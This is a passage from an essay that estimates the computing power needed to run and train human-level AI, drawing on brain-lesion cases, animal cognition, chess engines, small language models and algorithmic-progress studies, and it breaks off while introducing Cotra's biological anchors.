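| Bisten and colleagues | 22 | 12 (median) | Group medians of 72 and 86 (verbal), 65 and 74 (nonverbal) |
| Paul | 35 | 6.6 on average | 42–98 |

Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) report the best results in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain*. They scanned six adults with one hemisphere, all of whom had verbal scores in or above the normal range. They chose people who functioned well, so the six are a poor guide to the typical patient. This selection doesn't undermine an upper bound on the computing power needed, since one working example is enough. But the example is one of ordinary ability, and none of these studies includes anyone who does science at von Neumann's level.

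Even the successful patients lost something. People with one hemisphere typically can't see one side of the visual field and have a weak arm and leg on that side. Children in Pulsifer's study complained that they couldn't ride a bicycle or use scissors easily. Losing the left hemisphere, which normally handles language, tends to be worse. *Global Neurocognitive Outcomes and Daily Living Skills after Pediatric Hemispherectomy* (Paul, 2026), a preliminary analysis, reports an average IQ of 81 after surgery on the right hemisphere and 63 after surgery on the left. The analysis left out patients who couldn't speak, so the true averages are probably lower.

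When the right hemisphere takes over language, spatial skills may suffer, which neuropsychologists call crowding. In *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect*, Bisten, Grün and colleagues (2025) counted a patient as crowded if verbal IQ was at least 10 points above nonverbal IQ. Median verbal and nonverbal IQs were 86 and 65 in the crowded group, and 72 and 74 in the other group. The two medians add up to nearly the same total in both groups, as if each hemisphere had a fixed capacity to divide between the two skills. Sorting people by the gap between their scores would produce part of this pattern anyway. Still, it would be odd for language to displace other skills if one hemisphere had ten times the capacity it needed.

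A young brain's ability to reorganise itself, a common explanation for good outcomes, may be less important than it sounds. *Reorganization of the Social Brain* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2021) studied four adults of near-average intelligence, one of whom had surgery as late as age 20. *Case Report* (Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a man who lost nearly all of his right hemisphere to a stroke at 39. Three years later he went back to part-time work as a graphic designer. Six years after the stroke, most of his test results were in the low normal range, though he did badly at recognising incomplete pictures. His language had presumably always been in his left hemisphere, which he kept, so his case doesn't show that an adult could recover equally well from losing that one.

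### People without a cerebellum

The cerebellum holds about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. A few people are born without one. *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) describes a 24-year-old married woman with a daughter, and counts eight earlier living cases. She first stood unaided at 4 and walked at 7, and nobody could understand her speech until she was 6. As an adult she walked unsteadily, slurred her words and had a mild mental impairment.

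Other people born without a cerebellum have done better. *Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (Leck and Pickett, 2021) describes a 55-year-old accountant, who had gone to a doctor about back pain, and a 70-year-old retired mechanic. Both had had poor balance since childhood, and neither knew the cause until a scan late in life. But the review *Small but Mighty* calls it a "neuromyth" that such people have intact abilities, and reports that every well-studied case shows some impairment of both movement and thinking.

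Tests of skills a person already has can also miss what the cerebellum contributes to learning. In eyeblink conditioning, a signal comes shortly before a puff of air to the eye, and after enough repetitions people blink at the signal. In *Absence of associative motor learning and impaired time perception*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2018) tried this with a 26-year-old, apparently the same woman Yu's team had described. She could walk and talk, but after a week of intensive training she still hadn't learned to blink in time. Spare tissue may therefore matter more for learning an ability than for using it, and the same may be true of spare memory in a machine.

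Evidence from people with a single hemisphere limits this argument. One of Kliemann's six adults had surgery at three months and later scored 91 on verbal comprehension, so this person learned a language with half a cerebrum. *Hemihydranencephaly*, a review of people born with only one hemisphere, finds that most of them can keep learning across many kinds of mental task.

### The same cases in FLOP/s

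We can convert these cases into computing power using Byrnes's rule of one operation per spike at a synapse. For a whole brain with 10¹⁴ synapses and one spike per second at each synapse, the rule gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

A person with one hemisphere has roughly half the usual number of synapses, which gives an estimate of 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. The true figure could be higher if the remaining synapses are more active than normal, but nobody has measured that.

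Losing the cerebellum makes even less difference, although it contains most of the brain's neurons. Nearly all of its neurons are tiny granule cells with about four inputs each. Most of its synapses are on some 15 million large Purkinje cells, which have up to about 200,000 each, or 3 × 10¹² in total. Subtracting those leaves 9.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, a saving of 3%. Counting neurons instead of synapses would give a saving of 80%, but that is still only a factor of five.

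By this rule, an RTX 4090 falls just short of a whole brain but easily exceeds half of one. Halving the estimate matters little, though, because Carlsmith's figures for the same synapses range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

### The disputed cases of hydrocephalus

Some cases of hydrocephalus would lower the estimate much further if the original reports were right. In hydrocephalus, fluid builds up in the cavities inside the brain and presses the tissue against the skull. In the 1970s the British paediatrician John Lorber scanned about 600 people who had had the condition. According to *Long-term memory*, by the biochemist Donald Forsdyke, fluid filled 95% of the skull in 60 of them, and half of those had above-average IQs. One was a student with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics. Lorber said the student's brain tissue was about a millimetre thick where 4.5 centimetres is normal, and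 that he couldn't tell whether the brain weighed 50 grams or 150.

If the student had 100 grams of ordinary brain tissue instead of 1,400, the rule would give 7 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about a fourteenth of the usual figure. But Lorber never published these results in a peer-reviewed journal, as Reville notes in *Maybe our brains aren't so important after all*. Reville also mentions a French civil servant, a married father of two, who led a normal life even though his scan in a 2007 *Lancet* paper showed a similar cavity. His IQ was 75, so his case doesn't support the claim that such people are often brighter than average. In *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence*, the essayist Gwern Branwen rejects both the claim that the condition removes 95% of the brain and the claim that intelligence often survives it unharmed.

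A scan can show that a whole structure is missing. In the people without a cerebellum, MRI found only fluid in its place, and in some of them no arteries leading there. When tissue is squashed and stretched, a scan shows how much space it takes up but not how many neurons or synapses it contains. BioEdge's *You’ve heard of half-wits. How about 5%-wits?* summarises the blogger Neuroskeptic's argument that the grey matter in these squashed brains looks intact and that the white matter may be compressed instead of lost. Grey matter contains most of the synapses, and white matter mainly the long fibres between regions. If Neuroskeptic is right, the operation count for these brains is close to normal.

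This can't be reconciled with Lorber's description of the student. A skull that holds 1,400 cubic centimetres has an inner surface of about 600 square centimetres, so a one-millimetre lining would contain 60 cubic centimetres of tissue. A normal cortex has a volume of about 500 cubic centimetres, since it is 2.5 millimetres thick and covers about 2,000 square centimetres when spread flat. To fit inside the skull as a lining, it would have to be more than 8 millimetres thick. Either the student had lost most of his grey matter, or Lorber's one-millimetre figure came from the thinnest spot on a blurry early scan. Nobody can settle which without the scans. In *Abstracts from Hydrocephalus 2023* (2023), a team of London neurosurgeons and neuropsychologists still described a lack of objective data on the mental abilities of adults with long-standing enlarged cavities.

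### Small-brained humans

Healthy modern brains can differ in weight by a factor of two. The novelist Anatole France's brain weighed about 1,000 grams and Ivan Turgenev's about 2,000. Some extinct humans had much smaller brains. *Homo naledi*, which lived in southern Africa roughly 300,000 years ago, had a brain of about 460 to 610 cubic centimetres, compared with about 1,350 for people today.

In 2023 the palaeoanthropologist Lee Berger and his team announced that *Homo naledi* had buried its dead deep in the Rising Star cave system and had engraved the walls. Reviewers of the papers found the evidence inadequate. Other researchers objected that the bodies could have reached the chambers without burial. They also objected that nobody had dated the engravings or shown that *Homo naledi* made them. The team published a revised case for burial in 2025, and the dispute continues. *Homo floresiensis*,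 from the Indonesian island of Flores, had an even smaller brain, at about 420 cubic centimetres, and archaeologists found stone tools with its remains.

Even if Berger is right about everything, these brains were a third to nearly half the size of ours, so they would lower the estimate by only a factor of two or three. Burial and stone tools also fall far short of the work human-level AI is supposed to do.

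### Crows, parrots and bees

Birds pack their neurons much more densely than mammals do. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted bird neurons and found that a raven has nearly as many in its pallium, the counterpart of our cortex, as some monkeys have in theirs. A large parrot can have more than those monkeys.

| Animal | Brain | Neurons | Neurons in cortex or pallium | FLOP/s by the same rule |
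|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 1 mg | 1 million | – | 10⁹ |
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion | 3 × 10¹² |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion | 4 × 10¹² |
| Rhesus monkey | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion | 7 × 10¹² |
| Human | 1,400 g | 86 billion | 16 billion | 10¹⁴ |

The last column assumes that birds and monkeys have about 1,200 synapses per neuron, as people do. That assumption is little more than a guess. For the honeybee, the column uses Byrnes's figure of a billion synapses.

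These small brains solve some hard problems. New Caledonian crows have fitted short sticks together to make a tool long enough to reach food. A Goffin's cockatoo opened a box with five different locks in under two hours without help. In a 2017 experiment, ravens chose and kept a tool for a box they wouldn't see again until the next day. The researcher Johan Lind replied that a program that can't plan, and only learns which objects have led to rewards, would make similar choices.

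Honeybees can learn the idea of "same". Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained them in 2001 to enter a maze past one colour and then choose the arm marked with the same colour. The bees could then match striped patterns never seen in training. Other experiments suggest that bees can tell small numbers apart, but Vera Vasas and Lars Chittka showed in 2019 that a simulated network of four neurons can do this if it scans the items one by one, as bees do. An ability that sounds impressive can take very little computation, so a list of such abilities is weak evidence of how close an animal is to human intelligence.

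### A crow built for science

Christiano's suggestion that a crow-sized mind designed for science might outdo people rests on a comparison with chess. Players feel that a hard game takes all the intelligence they have, yet tiny programs beat them. The effort they feel reflects how badly suited human brains are to chess, and is almost no guide to how much computation the game requires. The difficulty we feel in doing science could be just as misleading about the computation science requires. In the same passage, which Byrnes quotes in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Christiano also says that cheap AIs at about a crow's level could do a significant part of people's intellectual work.

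By the rule used above, a mind the size of a raven's would need about 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s, a thirtieth of what an RTX 4090 can do. This is a far larger reduction in computing power than any well-documented human case supports.

The obvious reply is that chess is a poor guide to other work. A chess program has complete information, a short list of legal moves and a rule that says who won, so it can test millions of sequences of moves by calculation alone. A scientist has to decide which question to ask, and often waits months for an answer. Programs that beat grandmasters also didn't bring engineers any closer to machines that could see or hold a conversation. The language model that passed for human in five-minute chats used about ten thousand times as many operations per second as the phone that beat grandmasters. Christiano concedes part of this, since he thinks it "pretty clear" that science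 makes better use of human brains than chess does.

The reply shows that we can't infer how much computing power science needs from how much chess needs. It doesn't show that science needs a lot, and Christiano claimed only that a scientist with a crow-sized brain is conceivable. No crow does science, so crows don't demonstrate that it's possible. To turn his suggestion into an upper bound, someone would have to write a program that does science with that much computing power.

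## What AI systems show about the computing needed to run and train them

AI systems already do some of the work that human-level AI would have to do, so the computation they use is a firmer upper bound on what that work needs than any estimate from the brain. Developers keep matching old results with less computation, which means the earlier programs used more than the tasks required.

A model that takes little computing power to run may have gained its abilities from an enormous training run, so the computing needed for each has to be considered separately.

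### The same score from a smaller model

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how many parameters a language model needs for a given test score. They trained six sizes of small reference model, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and used them, together with some existing models, to fit a curve that predicts score from size. For any other model, the curve then gives the size of the reference model that would score equally well. They call this the model's effective size, and define

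density = effective size ÷ actual size.

A model with 2 billion parameters has a density of 3 if it scores as well as a reference model with 6 billion would. A study of 29 open models on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Four months after Mistral-7B's release, MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched it with about a third of the parameters. A later version of the study covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls by a factor of about 11 each year.

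Epoch AI compared the best models of any size with the best that fit on one top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090. In its data, which end in August 2025, the small models matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The scores below are for GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science where guessing scores 25%.

| Leading model | Score | Smaller model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
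| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 31% | Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters (June 2024) | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 60% | DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen3, 8 billion (May 2025) | 61% |
| o1 (December 2024) | 75% | EXAONE 4.0, 32 billion (July 2025) | 74% |

Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed. That would be 67 times as many as Gemma 2 has.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score also drops five- to tenfold a year. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers account for part of this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that better methods alone cut the price about 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

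A smaller model doesn't always use less computation, though, because it may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, as many recent models do. A model with 27 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens performs about 5.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, as many as a model a hundred times its size that answers in 100 tokens. The density figures are based only on parameter counts, so they leave out this extra computation.

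The rate of improvement also depends on which tests are used. AIMultiple, a technology research site, divided the scores of 99 models by the resources they use. It reported that the average score per unit of resource rose by 48% from 2024 to 2025 on an older group of tests, and by 362% on a harder group.

The number of parameters needed to store facts doesn't seem to be falling. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li tested this with 1,400 questions about facts that nobody can work out, such as the year in which a minor institution was founded. Specifying one year between 1500 and 2025 takes about nine bits, because there are about 500 possibilities. If the densing law applied to facts, scores on these questions would rise by about 1.3 percentage points a month among models of the same size. Across 100 open-weight models, Li found a rise of 0.13 points a month, which is statistically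 indistinguishable from zero. He concludes that developers can pack reasoning into fewer parameters but that each fact still takes up its own bits.

### What one gaming card can run

In May 2026 the blog Intelligibberish (2026) ranked the models that fit on an RTX 4090 graphics card when each parameter is stored in 4 bits. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, came first. It scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. It produces 30 to 40 tokens a second on the card, several times faster than people talk, but storing its parameters in 4 bits may make it somewhat less accurate.

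At two operations per parameter, generating 35 tokens a second takes about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 2% of the card's maximum. Memory limits the speed more than computation does. The parameters occupy about 13.5 GB of the card's 24 GB, and the card has to read all of them for every token, so it can't exceed 74 tokens a second.

A related model, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, largely avoids the bandwidth limit. It is a mixture of experts, a model whose parameters are divided into many groups, only a few of which are used for any one token. It uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, runs at 100 to 120 tokens a second and still scores 73.4%. Byrnes imagined something similar for human memories, most of which lie dormant until a thought points to them. The model's inactive parameters must still be in memory. Li found that a mixture-of-experts model's total size predicts its knowledge of facts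 better than the number of parameters it uses at once does.

This second model performs about 7 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, slightly less than the 10¹² that Byrnes guesses might be enough for a human-level mind, but it is far from human-level. Both models fail about a quarter of the bug repairs, even though SWE-bench suits AI models because a program can check every repair. Even leading models did badly at METR's open-ended tasks, so there is little reason to expect a model that fits on a gaming card to do them well. Its knowledge is also limited. In Li's tests, when given a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations, even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name the person's field and one real piece of their work.

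Larger open models still outperform those that can run on a single consumer graphics card. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that it would take roughly 18 months before a model running on one RTX 5090 could match GLM 5.2, one of the largest open models at the time of his talk.

### Chess, the longest record

Language models have shrunk for only a few years. Chess programs provide a much longer record, and the game hasn't changed in the meantime.

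Hsu, who designed the chips for Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, wrote in *IBM's Deep Blue chess grandmaster chips* (1999) that a redesigned chip could search about 30 million positions a second and might let a desktop PC beat the world champion. Ten years later, the phone program Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament while searching fewer than 20,000 positions a second. Its results were worth a rating of 2938, as Evans reports in *Pocket Fritz 4 wins Mercosur Cup in Argentina (ELO = 2938)*. Kasparov's highest rating was 2851. The comparison is rough because the phone's opponents were weaker than he was, but most of the improvement clearly came from choosing better positions to examine.

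*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) examines how well a modern chess program, Stockfish 8, plays with less and less computing power. Stockfish 8 has a rating of about 3,400 on recent hardware. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that it would still reach about 3,000 on a 300-megahertz PC from 1997, and would fall to Kasparov's level only on a 100-megahertz 486, a PC chip from 1994. By that estimate, an ordinary PC had enough computing power to match Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did, but no program that good existed yet.

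That PC is roughly as powerful as a home computer from 1995, and Yudkowsky guesses that people might one day run a human-level mind on such a machine. The chess example makes his guess less absurd, since it shows that the hardware of the time could do far more than programmers then knew how to make it do. But chess is a single task with simple rules, so the example doesn't make his guess likely.

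*Measuring hardware overhang* also found that chess programs based on neural networks handle slow hardware worse than older designs do. The best method for a fast machine may therefore be a poor choice for a slow one. If the same is true of general intelligence, engineers could spend decades shrinking today's designs without finding the program that needs the least computation.

### A network of seven million parameters

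Some very small networks do well on hard tests. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, published the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters. It solved 45% of the puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI, more than many large language models of the time, and 8% of those in the second. At 16 bits each, its parameters take up 14 MB and would fit in the memory of a 286.

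The network starts with a rough solution and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. It then revises both repeatedly, each time using the puzzle and the current solution and notes.

A full grid has 900 cells, so one pass of the network over it takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ operations. The network makes a few hundred passes in each attempt. It also tries up to 1,000 altered copies of the puzzle, with colours swapped or the grid rotated, and chooses its answer by a vote among the results. The total is roughly 3 × 10¹⁵ operations, which would take an RTX 4090 about 40 seconds and a 286 about a century.

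The model doesn't show that a general mind could be this small. It can't read or hold a conversation, and Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate networks for Sudoku and for mazes. The network for ARC-AGI also trained on the solved cases that come with the test puzzles, and it learns a separate code for each puzzle. It needs more training before it can attempt a new puzzle, whereas a person can start after looking at the solved cases. Chollet designed the test to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills, but this network gets its score by training at length on one narrow kind of skill. The model therefore gives an upper bound only on the computing needed for that kind of puzzle.

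### How much better training has become

The usual estimate of progress in training comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a standard formula for a model's loss, or average error in predicting text:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and A, B, α and β are constants. They then assumed that each year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed factors, and estimated those factors from the data. The training compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over the whole period, this made training about 22,000 times as efficient.

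Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find where the factor of 22,000 came from. They trained small models with and without the main inventions of the period. Together these inventions reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of 10. Other inventions, whose savings they took from the literature, added less than another factor of 10, so the total was under 100.

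They attribute most of the gap to inventions that save more at larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical example of a method that halves the computation needed for a training run of 10¹⁵ FLOP but cuts it a thousandfold for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The real example is the transformer, which replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Gundlach and colleagues' transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than their LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. If the trend continues up to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of training computation for a notable model in 2023, the saving is 352-fold.

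A better balance between model size and amount of text contributes another factor of 3.7 at that scale, and all other improvements together contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplying these by the earlier factors gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold. For a training run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, which an RTX 4090 can perform in two minutes, the gain since 2012 may be just 20-fold. Much of what looks like steady invention may therefore come from using a few inventions at ever larger scale.

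The weak point in Gundlach and colleagues' work is the extrapolation. Their largest models had under 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that they stretch the results across five orders of magnitude. The essay also argues that better training data may account for most of the progress that people credit to algorithms. Its best guess, which includes the later stages of training, is that the computation needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

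Other estimates are spread just as widely. Epoch AI gets about sixfold a year from its index of capabilities. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the cheapest model to reach each level of ability after the leaders have passed it, and gets 16-fold or 60-fold depending on how it averages the levels. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute for a fixed result |
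|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Epoch AI, from its capability index | 6-fold |
| Epoch AI, best guess with later training stages | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| MIRI, catching up with the leaders | 16- to 60-fold |

The estimates differ partly because they use different measures of performance. The first two use how well a model predicts text, and the last uses test scores, which developers can raise by training a model on similar questions or on the answers of larger models.

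A comparison of training costs supports the lower figures. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes discusses nanochat, a small program that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73, or about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could explain a factor of 6, better learning methods a factor of 5, tuning the software to the chips a factor of 2.5, and better training text a factor of 8. Together, the factors other than hardware would reduce the cost a hundredfold in seven years, or slightly less than twofold a year.

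### A lifetime of learning against a training run

Human learning provides another upper bound on the computing needed for training. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain's abilities. At that rate, 30 years of life, or about 10⁹ seconds, would take about 10²⁴ FLOP. At Byrnes's lower figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the first 20 years would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

The largest AI training runs already exceed both lifetime estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says they have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates about 3 × 10²⁶ for the leading runs of 2026. That is 300 lifetimes by the first estimate and 5,000 by the second. The resulting models contain far more knowledge than any person has but still can't do everything a person can, so the ratio doesn't cleanly measure how inefficient the training is.

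If the brain estimates are right, 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to learn what an adult knows, but only for a learner that starts with a newborn's brain. The figure excludes whatever computation it took for evolution to produce that brain.

### Forethought's twelve orders of magnitude

In 2025, Forethought used the lifetime figure to estimate how much more efficient AI training could become through software alone. It assumed that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10²⁹ FLOP, because it expected the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 to be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, a person would learn with 10⁵ times less computation than GPT-6, which leaves room for software to improve training efficiency by that factor.

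Forethought then argued that efficiency could improve beyond the brain's, because people spend little of their lives on focused study, their lessons could be much better, and evolution had to work with slow biological parts. It estimated this further improvement at 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15, and took 12 as the midpoint.

The assumption about GPT-6 was wrong. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September 2026, when it led the capability index in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute, but it could not have reached 10²⁹ FLOP. The largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At about 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, 10²⁹ operations would take more than two years at full speed, and over ten years at the 20% of capacity that Fu says training runs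 often use.

If we use 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead, the gap to a human lifetime is 2.5 orders of magnitude, and the total room is 6.5 to 12.5 orders of magnitude. This still assumes that GPT-6's operations are as useful as the brain's, which we chose only as a convenient starting point.

The correction doesn't change the smallest amount of training compute the estimate implies, which depends only on the lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP and the extra room of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude below it. That gives a range of 10¹⁴ to 10²⁰ FLOP. An RTX 4090 can perform the midpoint, 10¹⁷ FLOP, in 20 minutes.

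No known law rules out training a human-level AI with 10¹⁷ FLOP. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 280 million parameters could hold the 10⁹ bits that Landauer estimated for human memory, and 10¹⁷ FLOP would be enough to train it on about 60 million tokens, or several hundred books. Nobody knows how to produce a human-level AI from so little text in 20 minutes. The range of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude is a judgement about how much learning could improve. It doesn't come with a method for achieving any of that improvement, so it gives neither a lower nor an upper bound.

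### Why people seem so cheap to train

Byrnes estimates that training a person takes 20 times as much computation as a year of that person's work, because a brain computes at about the same rate whether it is learning or working, and growing up takes 20 years. Karnofsky's corresponding figure for AI, several hundred million, is for a future human-level system.

Existing models fall between Karnofsky's ratio and the human one. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. Running it for a year at five tokens a second takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so training took roughly 300,000 times as much computing as a year of running does. That ratio is a thousandth of Karnofsky's and 15,000 times the human one.

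One explanation, which Byrnes attributes to the researcher Carl Shulman in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, is that people die before they finish learning. A common rule for language models, from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, is to use about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses counts as a parameter, the brain should learn from 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which would take about 13 million years at five tokens a second, nonstop. More learning time might have made our ancestors smarter, but they would have died of other causes long before learning from that many tokens.

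Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts it explains most of the difference. He believes the brain stores far less than its synapses could hold. If it stores 10 GB, a language model with 22 billion parameters could hold the same amount, and the same rule would call for about 2,800 years of learning. He also points out that people's skills often level off well within a lifetime, which would be odd if they had barely begun to learn. He sees little reason to expect a rule for transformers to apply to the cortex.

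Another possibility is that evolution did most of the training and a person's 20 years of learning are only the last stage. Byrnes doubts this too, because he expects engineers to find the brain's settings fairly easily. The genome holds at most 0.8 GB, but that doesn't rule out extensive training by evolution, since a short program can take a very long search to find.

The ratio of training compute to running compute is partly a business decision. Developers can train a small model on much more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, which takes more training compute but yields a model that needs less compute to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much training compute cuts running compute tenfold. That trade is worthwhile for a company that will run millions of copies, whereas a person's education benefits only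 one brain. Because developers choose to make this ratio high, it is weak evidence of how much training compute human-level AI would require.

### Whether small models depend on large ones

Many researchers doubt that small models prove much about how little computing AI needs, because developers often make them with the help of large ones. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large model's answers rather than learning only from ordinary text, so small models improve as the large ones do. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and took only 3% of BERT's training compute. Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that distillation is the main reason running a model of fixed quality keeps getting cheaper.

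If he is right, the computation counted for training a small model should include the computation used for its teacher. The 8-billion-parameter model that matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA learned from DeepSeek-R1, which is more than 80 times its size, so it isn't evidence that a small training run would have been enough. It is still good evidence of how much computation is needed to run a model that scores this well on GPQA, because once trained it runs without DeepSeek-R1.

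Xiao and colleagues report that distilled models usually have a lower density than the originals. This seems to contradict Byrnes, but both can be true, because a small model can be less dense than its teacher and still denser than the previous year's models of its size.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most of the improvement in the leading models to training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period it studied. Better methods mattered more for models below the frontier. Large machines may also be necessary for finding good methods. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a University of Chicago team reports that the most important advances took a lot of computation to develop and test.

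This is a strong argument about how engineers will get to human-level AI, but it doesn't set a minimum for the computing power needed to run the finished program. Stockfish could match Kasparov on a 1994 PC, even though its developers tested their changes in millions of games on modern machines and might never have found the program without those machines.

A more serious objection is that a small model can match a leading model on one test without matching its breadth. In Epoch AI's data, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, with about 4 billion parameters, scored 61% on GPQA in August 2025, one point more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored in October 2024. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many more subjects, Hunyuan scored 52% and Claude 77%. Epoch AI also warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the real lag behind the leaders may be longer than 6 to 12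 months.

How much this matters depends on the kind of breadth that human-level work requires. If the work requires broad factual knowledge, models already have more than they need. Byrnes thought that even GPT-3 held a hundred times as much as a person does, and a smaller model can look facts up. If the work requires coping with many kinds of unfamiliar problems, we don't know whether the computing needed is falling as fast as test scores suggest, because developers can prepare for the tests that show the fastest fall.

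### Where the shrinking stops

If the size needed for a fixed score kept halving every 3.5 months, a model with a single parameter would match Qwen 3.6 27B in about ten years. The trend must therefore end well before then, but the data do not show when, because they include only the models that developers have built and not smaller ones that nobody has thought of.

Each new model that does an old job with less computation lowers the amount known to be enough for that job. A slowdown in these improvements wouldn't prove that the minimum was near. People used the school method of multiplication for centuries before anyone found a faster method for large numbers. The only known minimum that better training can't lower applies to facts that a machine must recall without looking them up. Nobody has found a comparable minimum for reasoning.

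## What a minimum would change in forecasts

Many forecasters estimate how much computing power human-level AI will need and how much people will be able to afford each year, then look for the first year when people can afford enough. Since nobody knows how much it will need, careful forecasters use a probability distribution for that amount. The chance that human-level AI is affordable in a given year is the share of the distribution at or below what people can buy that year.

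### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster's median estimate of the computing power needed to run a human-level AI is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so there is about a two-thirds chance that the requirement lies between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A machine with 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, slightly faster than an RTX 4090, is half a standard deviation below the median, so it has about a 31% chance of being enough.

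Suppose someone proves a minimum of 10¹³ FLOP/s. The forecaster has to discard the 16% of the distribution below it and rescale the other 84%. This leaves 15 of the original 31 percentage points, which become 18% after rescaling (15/84).

| Proved minimum (FLOP/s) | Chance that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is enough | New median requirement (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10¹⁰ | 30% | 1.04 × 10¹⁵ |
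| 10¹² | 26% | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10¹³ | 18% | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10¹⁴ | 0% | 6.2 × 10¹⁵ |

If affordable computing power grows tenfold every five years, a minimum of 10¹³ delays the median date by two years, and a minimum of 10¹⁰ delays it by about a month. A minimum therefore matters only if it is close to the computing power people already have. The minimums provable today, such as the time it takes to read the input, are too low to change the forecast.

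A working program would help more. If someone built a human-level AI that ran on 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the forecaster would discard every higher estimate, and the 31% would rise to 45%.

### Cotra's six anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known forecast of this kind. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation the methods of 2020 would need to train transformative AI, which would raise the growth of the world economy from about 3% a year to about 30%. She used six quantities from biology as starting points, or anchors.

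Four of the six anchors, all except lifetime and evolution, use the same formula:

training compute = F × H × N.

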